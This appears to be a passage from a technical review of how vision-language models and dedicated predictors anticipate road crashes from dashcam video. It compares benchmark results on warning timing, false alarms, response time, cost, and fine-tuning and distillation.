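The gap narrows when predictions are made further ahead. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) pooled footage from all four collections and had models judge the danger once a second. The models were supposed to warn during the five seconds before an event. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an AUC of 0.57 without training for the task. An open version of BADAS reached 0.61, and the paper's own system, a fine-tuned VLM, reached 0.69.

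*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a predictor trained on DADA-2000. On a version of AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, the predictor scored 0.75 half a second before the crash, 0.40 at one second and 0.17 at 1.5 seconds. Like the drivers in Korea, it improved sharply as the crash approached. Much of a trained predictor's advantage over an untrained VLM may come from making better use of the last second or two.

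### Results from newer models

Most of the VLMs in these comparisons date from 2025. Merakanapalli's master's thesis from May 2026, *Dashcam-Based Collision Anticipation (DCA) Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, still used that generation. It tested six models on 1,960 clips, and GPT-4o was the most accurate, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026), a later study of safety judgments that uses road accidents, includes the current models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

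*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks, including warning of collisions in Nexar videos. GPT-5.6-Luna had the best overall score, though only 46.6 out of 100, and a notable lead over the open models on predicting risk. The overall score is a weak measure of foresight because it also covers household monitoring and help with everyday jobs, and because a correct warning that comes two seconds late loses only about 10% of its credit, even if the cars have already collided. GPT-5.6-Luna also received just one frame per second and could look back at no more than 16 frames.

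## Warning at the right moment without false alarms

In a crash prediction test, the researchers choose where each clip ends and the model answers once. A warning system has to decide for itself when to warn, and stay silent the rest of the time. Learner drivers in the UK have had to pass a test of this ability since November 2002.

### The test for human drivers

Candidates watch 14 clips of everyday road scenes from the driver's position and click when they see a developing hazard. The government's page *Hazard perception test* gives the example of a parked car, which becomes a developing hazard only when its indicator flashes and it starts to move away, because the driver would then have to slow down. One clip has two hazards, so there are 15, each worth up to five points. The pass mark is 44 out of 75, according to *Pass mark and test result*.

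Each hazard has a scoring window. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, give the example of an oncoming emergency vehicle. The window opens when its blue lights and a narrow bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle reaches the bridge. A click in the first fifth of the window earns five points, and later clicks in the window earn fewer. Clicks outside the window earn no points and lose no points, but anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern scores zero.

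Helman and colleagues gave 16 of the official clips, containing 18 hazards, to 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The two groups clicked inside the windows at almost the same rate, 86% and 84%. The experienced drivers clicked earlier, averaging 55.6 against 48.3 on a scale where 100 means clicking the instant the window opens. In a five-second window, that gap would be about a third of a second. The learners did better on two of the hazards.

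Drivers with higher scores also tend to have fewer crashes, though the link is modest. In *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (2026), Raftery and Wundersitz consider the best evidence to be a 2011 study by Boufous and colleagues, which matched young drivers in New South Wales with official crash records. Those who had failed the state's hazard test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash in the following year as those who passed first time, but only men showed this increase. In the UK, Wells and colleagues found in 2008 that new drivers with high scores reported 4.5% fewer relevant crashes than those with the lowest passing scores. An American study found no correlation between scores and crashes.

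Raftery and Wundersitz also describe two weaknesses of this kind of test. A click shows when a person reacted but not what they reacted to, and a careful driver who reacts before the window opens gets no credit. Studies have not found that the second problem distorts people's scores, but both problems are more serious when the test is given to a model that warns very often.

### GPT-4o takes the test

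*Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, by Pei, Wu and colleagues at the University of Essex and Chinese universities, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 54 official practice clips. Both models were released in 2024, and neither passed. GPT-4o did pass the multiple-choice part of the theory test, averaging 88% against a pass mark of 86%, so not knowing the rules of the road was not the main problem.

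The models received frames 0.2 seconds apart, with up to 30 frames of history, and labelled each frame as hazard or no hazard. The last column of the table shows what a program would score by always answering "hazard".

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Always "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard frames flagged (of 272) | 270 | 265 | 272 |
| Safe frames flagged (of 1,223) | 1,139 | 962 | 1,223 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 19.2% | 21.6% | 18.2% |
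| F1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The models' failing result depends on a scoring rule that the official test does not have. Pei and colleagues gave credit for a hazard only if the stretch of video the model flagged overlapped enough with the official one. When the required overlap was 0.5 (the shared time divided by the total time covered by either), the models scored 50% and 48% of the available points, below the 59% needed to pass. When it was 0.2, they scored 100% and 94%. The totals imply that every credited hazard earned the full five points, presumably because the alarm was already on when the hazard began. In the official test, GPT-4o would probably have scored zero for clicking continuously.

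In one alarm, GPT-4o warned that a pedestrian in a green jacket on the pavement near the kerb might be about to cross, and advised slowing down and being ready to stop. As with the child at the kerb, the caution is sensible but does not distinguish a person who will step off from one who will not. Pei and colleagues suggest that the models lacked driving-specific training, that their general training had made them too cautious, and that the prompt may have encouraged caution, but they did not test these explanations separately.

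### How PaSBench-Video scores a warning

PaSBench, a 2025 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, tested whether models could spot risks in 416 cases that did not include video. According to Zhao and colleagues, who built its successor, PaSBench-Video, models missed 45% to 55% of the risks. PaSBench had no safe cases, so it could not measure false alarms.

PaSBench-Video, from June 2026, has 481 dangerous videos and 259 safe ones. Of the dangerous videos, 201 show driving, 201 daily life, 46 industrial work and 33 healthcare. The industrial and healthcare videos are AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model screened the candidate videos, keeping only those in which both classified the accident as predictable and avoidable. People then made the final selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the 13 models tested, so the selection may have favoured it.

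As described earlier, a model checks the latest three seconds of video every 0.3 seconds. Its summary of earlier events leaves out its own decisions, so it may have no record of the warnings it has already given.

The researchers score the warnings in four increasingly strict ways, all of which require a warning at least one second before the accident. The table gives results for three models, with some totals calculated from the published results for each type of video.

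| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned at any point before the deadline | 93.6% | 80.2% | 49.1% |
| Warned at some point between risk start and the deadline | 81.1% | 74.6% | 34.9% |
| First warning came in that interval | 30.8% | 28.1% | 18.9% |
| First warning came in that interval and named the right cause | 20.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Safe videos with at least one warning | 82.6% | 46.7% | 30.5% |

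Gemini's 20.0% was the best result on the strictest measure. A program that warned at every check would score close to 100% on the first two measures and close to 0% on the last two, because its first warning would nearly always come too early.

The second measure is closest to the British test, in which an early click isn't penalized if another follows inside the window. Gemini's 81% is slightly below the 84% of hazards that learners caught in Helman and colleagues' study, though the clips were different. But Gemini also gave an average of 29 warnings per clip of safe driving.

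Across all 13 models, only about 57% of well-timed first warnings named the right cause. In one video, a brown saloon pulled out of a parking space and the model warned about a turquoise bus. A click in the British test could hide the same mistake. Many of the warnings also left little time to act. Without the one-second deadline, the median correct first warning came 1.7 seconds before the accident, and 35% came less than a second before it. A human driver needs about two seconds in the kerb example.

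### How repeated checks multiply alarms

As the earlier example of a 1% error rate showed, small risks of a false alarm add up over repeated checks. For independent checks that each have a false-alarm probability *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, 24 checks give a 71% chance of a false alarm. At PaSBench-Video's rate, 24 checks take about seven seconds.

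Real checks are not independent, since consecutive windows share most of their frames. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 warnings per safe driving clip, which is about a third of the roughly 119 checks in an average clip. If those warnings had been independent, practically every clip would have contained one, yet 18% of the clips had none. The warnings must have come in long runs in some of the other clips.

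This affects which remedies could work. If a system sounded an alarm only after three warnings in a row, independent errors at a rate of 5% would cause a false alarm in fewer than 0.3% of 24-check stretches. But the rule would do little about a model that keeps flagging the same parked van, and it would delay every correct warning by 0.6 seconds, more than a quarter of the median time between the start of the risk and the accident in the driving videos.

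Showing a model its past warnings may not be enough either. In Cui and colleagues' test of video assistants, the eight general-purpose models were given their earlier responses but still tended to respond too often or repeat themselves. To penalise this, the test divides the credit for an event by the number of responses to it, so a model that warns ten times about one hazard gets at most a tenth of the credit. Four models trained to decide when to speak often missed events or responded late instead.

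### Why driving scores are lower

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning in 6.2% of dangerous driving videos and raised false alarms on 81.9% of safe ones. For daily-life videos, the figures were 56.2% and 22.7%. These figures cover only the video collections that supplied both dangerous and safe clips. Across all 201 dangerous videos of each type, the gap in well-timed warnings is narrower, with 12.4% for driving and 41.3% for daily life.

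Zhao and colleagues propose that models respond to how a scene looks and do not work out whether it will lead to harm. Danger at home often looks unusual, such as an open flame or a stranger at 2:30 in the morning, but on the road, a car merging safely looks much like one about to cause a crash. In driving videos, the first warning usually came before the risk started, in 90% of videos for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Their explanation would also fit the finding that harmless still images provoke false alarms, and the Korea University study's finding that models' scores barely rose as a crash approached.

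Zhao and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and part of the gap may exist simply because the daily-life videos allow more chances for a timely warning. The median time from risk start to accident is 11.9 seconds in the home-camera videos, which make up most of the daily-life videos, but only 2.5 seconds in the driving videos. Excluding the final second, a first warning would count at about 36 checks in the home videos and 5 in the driving videos.

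Suppose a program warns at random on 3% of checks, without looking at the video, and 26 checks come before the risk starts in both the home and driving videos. Its first warning would be well timed in 30% of the home videos and 6% of the driving videos. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than this on the home videos but no better on the driving videos. The study does not report the real chance level, which depends on the timing of each clip. The length of the interval does not affect the results on safe videos, so the contrast there between 81.9% and 22.7% is better evidence that ordinary traffic sets off alarms.

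The other two types of video fit the explanation less well. The researchers group healthcare with driving as areas where a model has to work out where a movement is leading. Yet the models' average on the strictest measure was slightly higher in healthcare (14.5%) than in daily life (12.9%). There are only 33 healthcare videos, and they were generated from prompts that required at least four seconds of visible warning, which may have made them easier.

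The researchers also argue that models can detect more dangers only by raising more false alarms. They base this on a moderate correlation of 0.64 between the strictest measure and the false-alarm rate, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and it should be wider still if models from the same company behave alike.

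The link looks weaker still in driving, where the correlation is only about 0.3 among the 11 models with published false-alarm rates. GPT-5.4 mini had the best score on the strictest measure, 11.4%, and raised alarms on 61% of safe clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alarms on 97% of safe clips and scored 3.5%. Beyond a certain point, extra alarms lower this score because the first alarm comes too soon.

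Some of those early warnings may have been reasonable. When the annotators were unsure where a risk began, they chose the later frame, so a model that reacted to the first faint sign could be marked wrong. But the prompt limited warnings to concrete, visible risks that required immediate action. Late labels also cannot explain the alarms on safe videos, because reviewers had removed any video with even a slight hazard from that group.

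### People and newer models on the same frames

Zhao and colleagues report no human scores, so PaSBench-Video does not show how well a person would do. *Same Clip, Different Moment*, from November 2026, partly answers this by comparing six models with three people, using some of the same videos and an adapted version of the same prompt. Each person or model saw five seconds of footage as 31 frames, decided whether to warn, and rated the risk on a five-level scale.

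On dangerous clips, people warned 25% of the time one second before the labelled risk start, 56% of the time half a second after it, and 84% of the time half a second before the accident. They also gave false alarms in 13% of windows from safe footage.

In 29% of 120 accident clips, most raters first warned before the labelled start of the risk. Most raters warned at one of the two earliest moments in only 10% of safe clips, so the early warnings were not all false alarms. The accident labels come from an older dataset, and PaSBench-Video's annotators may have been more or less strict. Still, people can see danger before the labelled start, so a benchmark that counts every early warning as an error will sometimes penalise good judgment.

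Some models warned too early, while others failed to warn of imminent accidents. One second before the risk started, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of clips, more than twice as often as people. Half a second before the accident, Kimi-K3.1-Pro warned in only 59% of clips and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL in 19%.

A separate measure compares each model's risk ratings just before and just after the labelled start, regardless of how readily the model warns. Like AUC, it is 0.5 at chance. The three people averaged 0.73, and the lowest scored 0.68. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 0.67, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.59. So the best of the newer models are close to the weakest of the three people at noticing that a situation has become more dangerous.

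The study also tested whether models were reacting to the hazard or just to the scene. Editing software erased the road user involved in the accident from 207 clips. A second version of the clips changed only that road user's colour, to check whether editing itself affected the answers. Half a second before the accident, the models' warning rate was 16 to 62 percentage points lower in the erased version than in the recoloured one, depending on the model.

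For some of these models, then, many warnings depend on a particular road user rather than the street as a whole. Other models kept warning after a clean edit, when a person looking at the same clip saw nothing to act on. But erasing a motorcyclist removes both the motorcycle's appearance and its movement, so the experiment does not show which of the two the models were using. A clip in which the motorcyclist rides harmlessly past would help separate them.

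### Asking about danger

Whether a model warns of danger also depends on the question it is asked. *From Sports to Safety* describes SPRINT, a sports benchmark from August 2026 with 2,440 videos of accidents and 448 of sport without an accident. The researchers cut each accident video at the first visible sign of trouble, such as an unstable take-off, and each safe video at its most vigorous moment. They then asked models either a neutral question about the current situation and what deserved attention, or a question about whether any danger was present or about to occur.

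| | Accident videos flagged | Safe videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, neutral question | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-5, danger question | 67% | 59% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, neutral question | 59% | 13% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, danger question | 88% | 88% |

Asking about danger more than doubled GPT-5's false alarms but raised the share of accidents it caught by only 3 percentage points. When asked about danger, ByteDance's Doubao model flagged safe videos exactly as often as accident videos, so its answers were no help in telling them apart. With the neutral question, it distinguished the two fairly well, an ability that a test using only the danger question would have missed.

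The questions differ in more than the word "danger", so the word alone may not explain the result. "Yes" may also be a fair answer to the danger question, since a gymnast in mid-air could always fall. That makes it a poor question for a warning system, which has to distinguish ordinary risk from an accident that is starting to happen.

The researchers also asked the danger question with only the first frame of each safe video and report comparable false alarms. A single frame shows no movement, so these warnings cannot have been a response to it. The results varied between models. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 33% of the safe videos when given the footage up to the most vigorous moment, but 18% when given only the first frame.

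Noticing trouble was again easier than identifying its cause. When asked the danger question, GPT-5 flagged 67% of accident videos at the first sign of trouble but identified the direct cause in only 33%. By the most obvious moment of the accident, it identified the cause in 63%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on SPRINT raised the share of accident videos it flagged at the first sign from 9% to 84% with the neutral question, but false alarms also rose, from 9% to 20%. With the danger question, false alarms fell from 33% to 24%. These false-alarm rates cover all 448 safe videos, about 80% of which would have been in the training data, so the rates on new videos could be higher.

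### Response time and cost

PaSBench-Video scores models as if they answered instantly. When Zhao and colleagues measured response times in May 2026, the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per check. A car at 50 km/h travels 49 m in that time, and the child at the kerb is only 30 m away. Correct first warnings came a median of 1.7 seconds before the accident, so a 3.5-second delay would have made most of them too late. Two small Qwen models running on the researchers' own hardware took more than 100 seconds per check.

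Checking one camera every three seconds, or 28,800 times a day, would have cost an estimated $49 to $109 a day with the open models and up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. Checking every 0.3 seconds, as in the test, would cost ten times as much.

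## Training models on the signs that precede a crash

*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that crashes are rare and that most driving datasets consist almost entirely of uneventful journeys. The failures described so far might therefore come from a lack of examples. Fine-tuning has already helped with narrower tasks involving the direction of moving objects (DeltaDirect), risk levels (the NuRisk model) and pedestrians about to cross (GLANCE-LT). Training on crashes and the moments before them tests this explanation more directly. If a model scores higher afterwards, it may foresee more crashes, or it may only describe them better or have learned a quirk of the dataset.

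### Marking the sign before the hazard

Suppose a van ahead brakes for no visible reason, and the child it is braking for is hidden in front of it. The brake lights are a precursor, a visible sign of a hazard that is still out of sight. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, first posted in November 2025, introduced PotentialRiskQA, a set of 523 driving scenarios that separates the two. Experts marked three moments in each video:

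- when the precursor first appears
- when the hazard itself comes into view
- when the collision happens, or would have happened without evasive action

The median time to the collision is about 2.9 seconds from the precursor but 1.5 seconds from the hazard. A surprised driver in the kerb example needs about two seconds, so acting on the precursor could prevent a crash that would happen if the driver waited for the hazard. The largest of the ten categories has 153 scenarios in which something blocks the view of another road user.

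PR-Reasoner is a VLM fine-tuned on these scenarios. It follows the four steps described earlier, from the scene to a suggested response, then adds a fifth that produces a standard command such as "slow down and keep lane". In one example, an SUV's brake lights come on ahead. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B detected nothing unusual and recommended keeping speed, while the fine-tuned version inferred a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down.

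Two experts summarised the risk in each scenario, and three VLMs then drafted, checked and merged the detailed answers. Experts audited 10% of the results, and 3.8% of those needed redoing. Each model trained on two general sets of driving questions before training on these answers.

### Better advice than foresight

The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Another VLM, Qwen-VL-max, scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the experts' account. A score of 0.33 means "weakly correct".

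| | Average of seven models, before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Risk recognition | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Avoiding unsupported risk claims | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Driving action | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Even after training, the average answer about the hidden risk was only a little better than weakly correct. The test set has about 78 scenarios, which makes the margin of error about 0.1, well above Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 0.03 in risk recognition.

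The advice improved much more, but every scenario contains a hazard, so slowing down is nearly always a good answer. A model could learn to recommend it without recognising any particular risk. The results for all 523 scenarios, most of which were in the training data, support this explanation. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B identified the risk less accurately than the original in five of the ten categories, yet its advice improved in all ten. For road users hidden at crossings and junctions, its risk score fell from 0.41 to 0.29 while its action score rose from 0.56 to 0.75. The study could not measure how often the model would slow down needlessly in ordinary traffic, because the set has no safe scenarios.

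How much training reduces unsupported claims depends partly on the prompt. All scores in the table come from the five-step prompt, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B did unusually badly with it. When that model was simply asked to state the risk and then respond, it scored 0.18 for avoiding unsupported claims, which cuts the gain from training from 0.22 to 0.08. The untrained InternVL3.5-4B scored 0.18 with another prompt, slightly above its trained version's 0.16.

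Training on the five steps separately, as well as on complete answers, helped Qwen3-VL-8B avoid unsupported claims. Its score on that measure was 0.26 with the separate steps and 0.10 without them, though its risk recognition hardly changed. Leaving out the general driving questions lowered the score for avoiding unsupported claims to 0.15 but raised risk recognition to 0.42. Even after learning the chain of reasoning, the model still had difficulty with motion and position. In 80.6% of the poor answers that the researchers inspected, it had attached the wrong position or action to a road user. Qwen3-VL-8B also took 2.35 seconds to answer, which would use up most of the 2.9 seconds between precursor and collision.

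### Recognising crashes already in the clip

Two other studies trained models on footage that includes the dangerous event, so they measure recognition rather than prediction. Zeng and colleagues built DVBench from 4,000 five-second clips recorded in instrumented cars at six US sites. Half the clips show normal driving, and the rest crashes and near-crashes. The 10,000 multiple-choice questions range from the weather to who caused an accident. DVBench repeats each question with the correct answer in every position and counts a model as correct only if it is right every time.

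None of the 14 models tested reached 40% overall. The best scores were 77% on weather and other conditions but only 30% on road users' behaviour and manoeuvres. Fine-tuning on 2,880 questions and answers raised Qwen2-VL-2B from 25.5% to 30.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 25.1% to 36.0%. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the questions, since explaining the technical terms in the prompt had already raised the 7B model from 10.6% to 25.1%, a larger gain than from fine-tuning. The results do not include a false-alarm rate for the normal clips.

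*VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two VLMs, Cosmos-Reason1 7B and NVILA-8B, to classify dashcam clips as a collision, a near-collision or normal driving. The 53,000 clips, each four to six seconds long, came from about 10,000 Nexar videos. The counts below are calculated from the published recall and accuracy on 198 test clips.

| | Cosmos-Reason1, before | After | NVILA, before | After |
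|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions recognised (of 66) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 46 |
| Near-collisions recognised (of 66) | 5 | 55 | 33 | 61 |
| Normal clips flagged (of 66) | 1 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 35% | 77% | 39% | 86% |

A lack of training examples explains part of the original failure. The proportion of collision clips also mattered. When collisions made up only about 1,000 of the 53,000 training clips, the fine-tuned model still recognised no collisions. Repeating the rare clips during training fixed this. A larger model, NVILA-33B, was no better than the 8B version.

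NVILA also became much less likely to flag normal clips, but it still flagged two of 66. An hour of driving contains 600 six-second clips, so at that rate it would raise about 18 false alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the normal clips come from videos that contain an incident elsewhere.

After training on written explanations, Cosmos-Reason1 was right 77% of the time when it answered directly but only 63% when it explained its answer first.

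### The same crash data in two kinds of model

The BADAS predictors are a useful comparison because they are not VLMs. They build on V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, without text. *BADAS* reports an average precision of 0.71 on Nexar validation clips with only a simple output layer trained on top of V-JEPA 2, and 0.93 after fine-tuning the whole model.

More crash data helped further. The version trained on Nexar's 1,500 public videos scored 0.86 on the Nexar test, and the one trained on 40,000 videos scored 0.91. Goldshmidt and colleagues reported in April 2026 that BADAS-2.0, trained on 178,500 videos, cut false alarms on safe test clips from 10.9% to 4.6%, with each clip checked once. Footage of rare hazards also helped, and early detection of animals rose from 66% to 79% of events.

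Goldshmidt and colleagues then fine-tuned two VLMs on Nexar data. The table shows the average precision published with BADAS-3.0. The April paper reports somewhat different Nexar scores for Cosmos-Reason2, 0.74 before fine-tuning and 0.86 after.

| | Nexar test | Rare scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B, original | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | 0.54 | 0.67 |
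| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning closed about four fifths of the gap between Cosmos-Reason2 and BADAS-2.0 on the Nexar test. Gemini's smaller gain is weaker evidence about the model, because Gemini trained on about 17,500 examples while Cosmos-Reason2 trained on 479,000 clips.

Models may lack training on ordinary driving as much as on crashes. A 22-million-parameter predictor trained from scratch on labelled clips had an average precision of 0.69 on the rare scenarios and gave false alarms on 36% of safe clips. Training it first on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos raised its average precision to 0.97 and lowered false alarms to 21%. Also training it to imitate the larger BADAS-2.0 reduced false alarms to 9%.

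There is also some evidence of better timing. Ten people trained in defensive driving marked when they would act in 726 dangerous events, at a median of 1.7 seconds beforehand. On the Nexar test, the version of BADAS trained on 1,500 videos warned an average of 4.9 seconds ahead, and the version trained on 40,000 warned 3.9 seconds ahead. *BADAS* treats very early warnings as likely false alarms, so the later average, along with better precision, is probably an improvement. However, a model that matched people's timing exactly would warn the driver in the kerb example too late.

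### Predictors that explain themselves

BADAS-Reason adds a text warning to a BADAS alarm. BADAS-2.0 picks the frame with the highest risk and draws boxes around the areas that most influenced its score. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B then describes the hazard in a sentence and gives a command of two to four words. Fine-tuning raised the share of commands that exactly matched the human-based label from 12.2% to 43.6%.

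Exact match is a strict test because it counts a different wording of the same command as wrong, so some of the gain may come from learning the preferred wording. The VLM receives one frame and has no part in the prediction, so its explanation is plausible but is not a record of what caused the alarm.

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Explainable Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to explain the scene and then predict whether a crash would follow. They fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2 (8.4 billion parameters) on five-second clips ending one, two or three seconds before a crash, and on an equal number of normal clips. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 85%.

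They then transferred this ability to the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student minimised

*L* = (1 − α)*L*₁ + α*L*₂,

where *L*₁ is the usual penalty for wrong text and *L*₂ is the average squared difference between the two models' activations, after a learned conversion to the same size. The researchers set α to 0.5 and matched all 28 layers. One second ahead, the student's accuracy was 84%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

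The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Time before the crash | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, recall | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| Teacher, false alarms | 13% | 25% | 15% |
| Untrained student, recall | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Untrained student, false alarms | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| Distilled student, recall | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| Distilled student, false alarms | 17% | 19% | 17% |

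The student caught no more crashes after training. Its whole improvement came from raising fewer false alarms, which is exactly what general-purpose VLMs need.

However, all the crash clips came from one collection, MM-AU, and all the normal clips from another, CCD. A model could separate them partly by differences in cameras, image compression or streets. The teacher's accuracy fell only slightly, from 87% one second ahead to 82% at three, which fits that explanation because such differences do not depend on how soon the crash happens. The Korean drivers described earlier did little better than chance 2.5 seconds ahead, though on different and shorter clips. In an extra test, Zhang and colleagues relabelled MM-AU crashes between other vehicles as safe, and accuracy rose to 92%. This is weak evidence against the shortcut because, judging by the published scores, few clips changed label.

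The explanations have a similar weakness. A text-only model wrote the training descriptions from short crash labels for the dangerous clips and from only the fact that they were safe for the normal ones. People checked 800 of the descriptions and found no critical errors. The study gives four examples of the trained models' explanations but does not score their accuracy.

Distillation cut the response time from 2.8 to 1.2 seconds on a workstation. A prediction from footage ending one second before a crash would still arrive after the impact, while one from footage ending three seconds before would arrive 1.8 seconds before the impact.

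### Whether the gains need motion

None of these studies reports a single-frame baseline for its trained VLM, but PR-Reasoner was tested with different numbers of frames. It recognised the hidden risk best with three frames covering one second. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the score fell from 0.44 with three frames to 0.39 with five and 0.36 with seven. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no evidence that a longer history of movement helped. Many precursors, such as brake lights or an overloaded lorry, are visible in one frame.

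Bhat and colleagues found the opposite when they trained and tested Cosmos-Reason1 at different frame rates. Its accuracy was 41% at one frame a second, 66% at 15 and 76% at 30. Collisions and near-collisions are often visible for less than half a second, so the higher rates may have helped only by capturing that moment. The researchers did not shuffle the frames to check whether their order mattered.

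Zhang and colleagues compared their VLM with a vision transformer, a model designed for images, trained on the same clips. The transformer scored 82.5% when predicting one second ahead, less than five points below the fine-tuned VLM. If the transformer judged frames individually, appearance alone accounts for most of the result.

### New cities and cameras

Most of these models were tested on clips from the same collections as their training clips. The fine-tuned Gemini was tested on other collections, and training it on Nexar videos raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.88 on footage from DoTA and from 0.83 to 0.93 on DADA-2000. Its false alarm rate is less certain, because the two test sets have only 40 and 38 safe clips. Each safe clip is the first four seconds of a video that later shows an accident.

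A model can also misjudge speed when the video comes from an unfamiliar camera. BADAS-3.0, which Goldshmidt and colleagues released in November 2026, estimates the car's speed from video. On Waymo's cameras, which were not in its training data, its estimates averaged about 76% of the true speed. With the same error, it would estimate that the car approaching the child at 50 km/h was going 38 km/h and would reach the child in 2.8 seconds instead of 2.2. Ten examples with known speeds were enough to correct most of the error.

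Crash predictions are harder to recalibrate in the same way, because fine-tuning a predictor for one car would require footage of that car crashing (*VAGNet*, 2026). *VAGNet* proposes using footage of the car's ordinary driving instead, which could at least teach the predictor what is normal from that camera.

### From hazard signal to steering and braking

*Vision and Language*, from February 2026, first tested whether CLIP could provide a hazard signal worth passing to the planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. The system compared each frame with captions for seven types of hazard. It raised an alarm in 96% of hazardous videos but also in 66% of normal ones. When a general "hazard" caption also had to match, it raised an alarm in 92% of hazardous videos and 30% of normal ones.

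Instead of that signal, the planning test gave a planner CLIP's numerical summary of the whole scene, along with one from DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The planner's average error over five seconds rose from 3.3 to 4.3 m, and its score from human raters fell from 7.3 to 6.8, with declines in scenes involving pedestrians and debris. According to the study, this happened because such summaries capture what a scene is about but not where things are, which is what a planner needs.

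PR-Reasoner's features had the opposite effect on NAVSIM, a planning test based on recorded drives. A simple planner scored 67.1 out of 100 with features from the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and 71.1 with features from PR-Reasoner. With PR-Reasoner's features, it made more progress along the road and had fewer collisions, so the gain did not come just from more cautious driving. But this planner's only other input was the car's own motion, so all its information about the road came from the VLM, whereas the planner in *Vision and Language* already had camera images. The gain may also come from PR-Reasoner's general driving training, which the comparison did not separate from its training on precursors. Specialised planners in the BADAS-3.0 comparison score about 90 on NAVSIM, though on a different selection of scenes.

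Written instructions helped another planner in *Vision and Language* avoid extreme errors in a few scenes. With about 20 such scenes removed, its average error was slightly higher with instructions (2.93) than without (2.88). Annotators wrote the instructions after seeing what the driver did, so an instruction like "stop at the curb" gave the planner the right decision, and the results don't show whether it could have reached that decision itself.

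BADAS-3.0 tests more strictly whether a planner can respond to danger without overreacting. It uses dashcam videos of real incidents, cut at the last moment when the driver could have avoided a collision. Each of the 89 incidents is paired with an earlier clip from the same video, before the hazard was visible. To pass, a planner must avoid the collision and must not brake or swerve sharply in the earlier clip. A planner that always brakes hard passes only 7% of pairs.

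BADAS-3.0 passed 39% of pairs, compared with 7% to 18% for the VLM-based planners and 45% for the recorded drivers. The test favours BADAS-3.0, which trained on dashcam footage, while most of the VLM-based planners normally use several cameras. A comparison of two versions of BADAS-3.0 that propose the same six paths is more informative. The version that chose the path most like a human driver's passed 20%. The version trained to prefer safer paths when its risk score was high passed 39%, with no more false alarms. In the additional pairs that this version passed, the six paths already included a safe one, but learning to imitate drivers had not taught the model to choose it.
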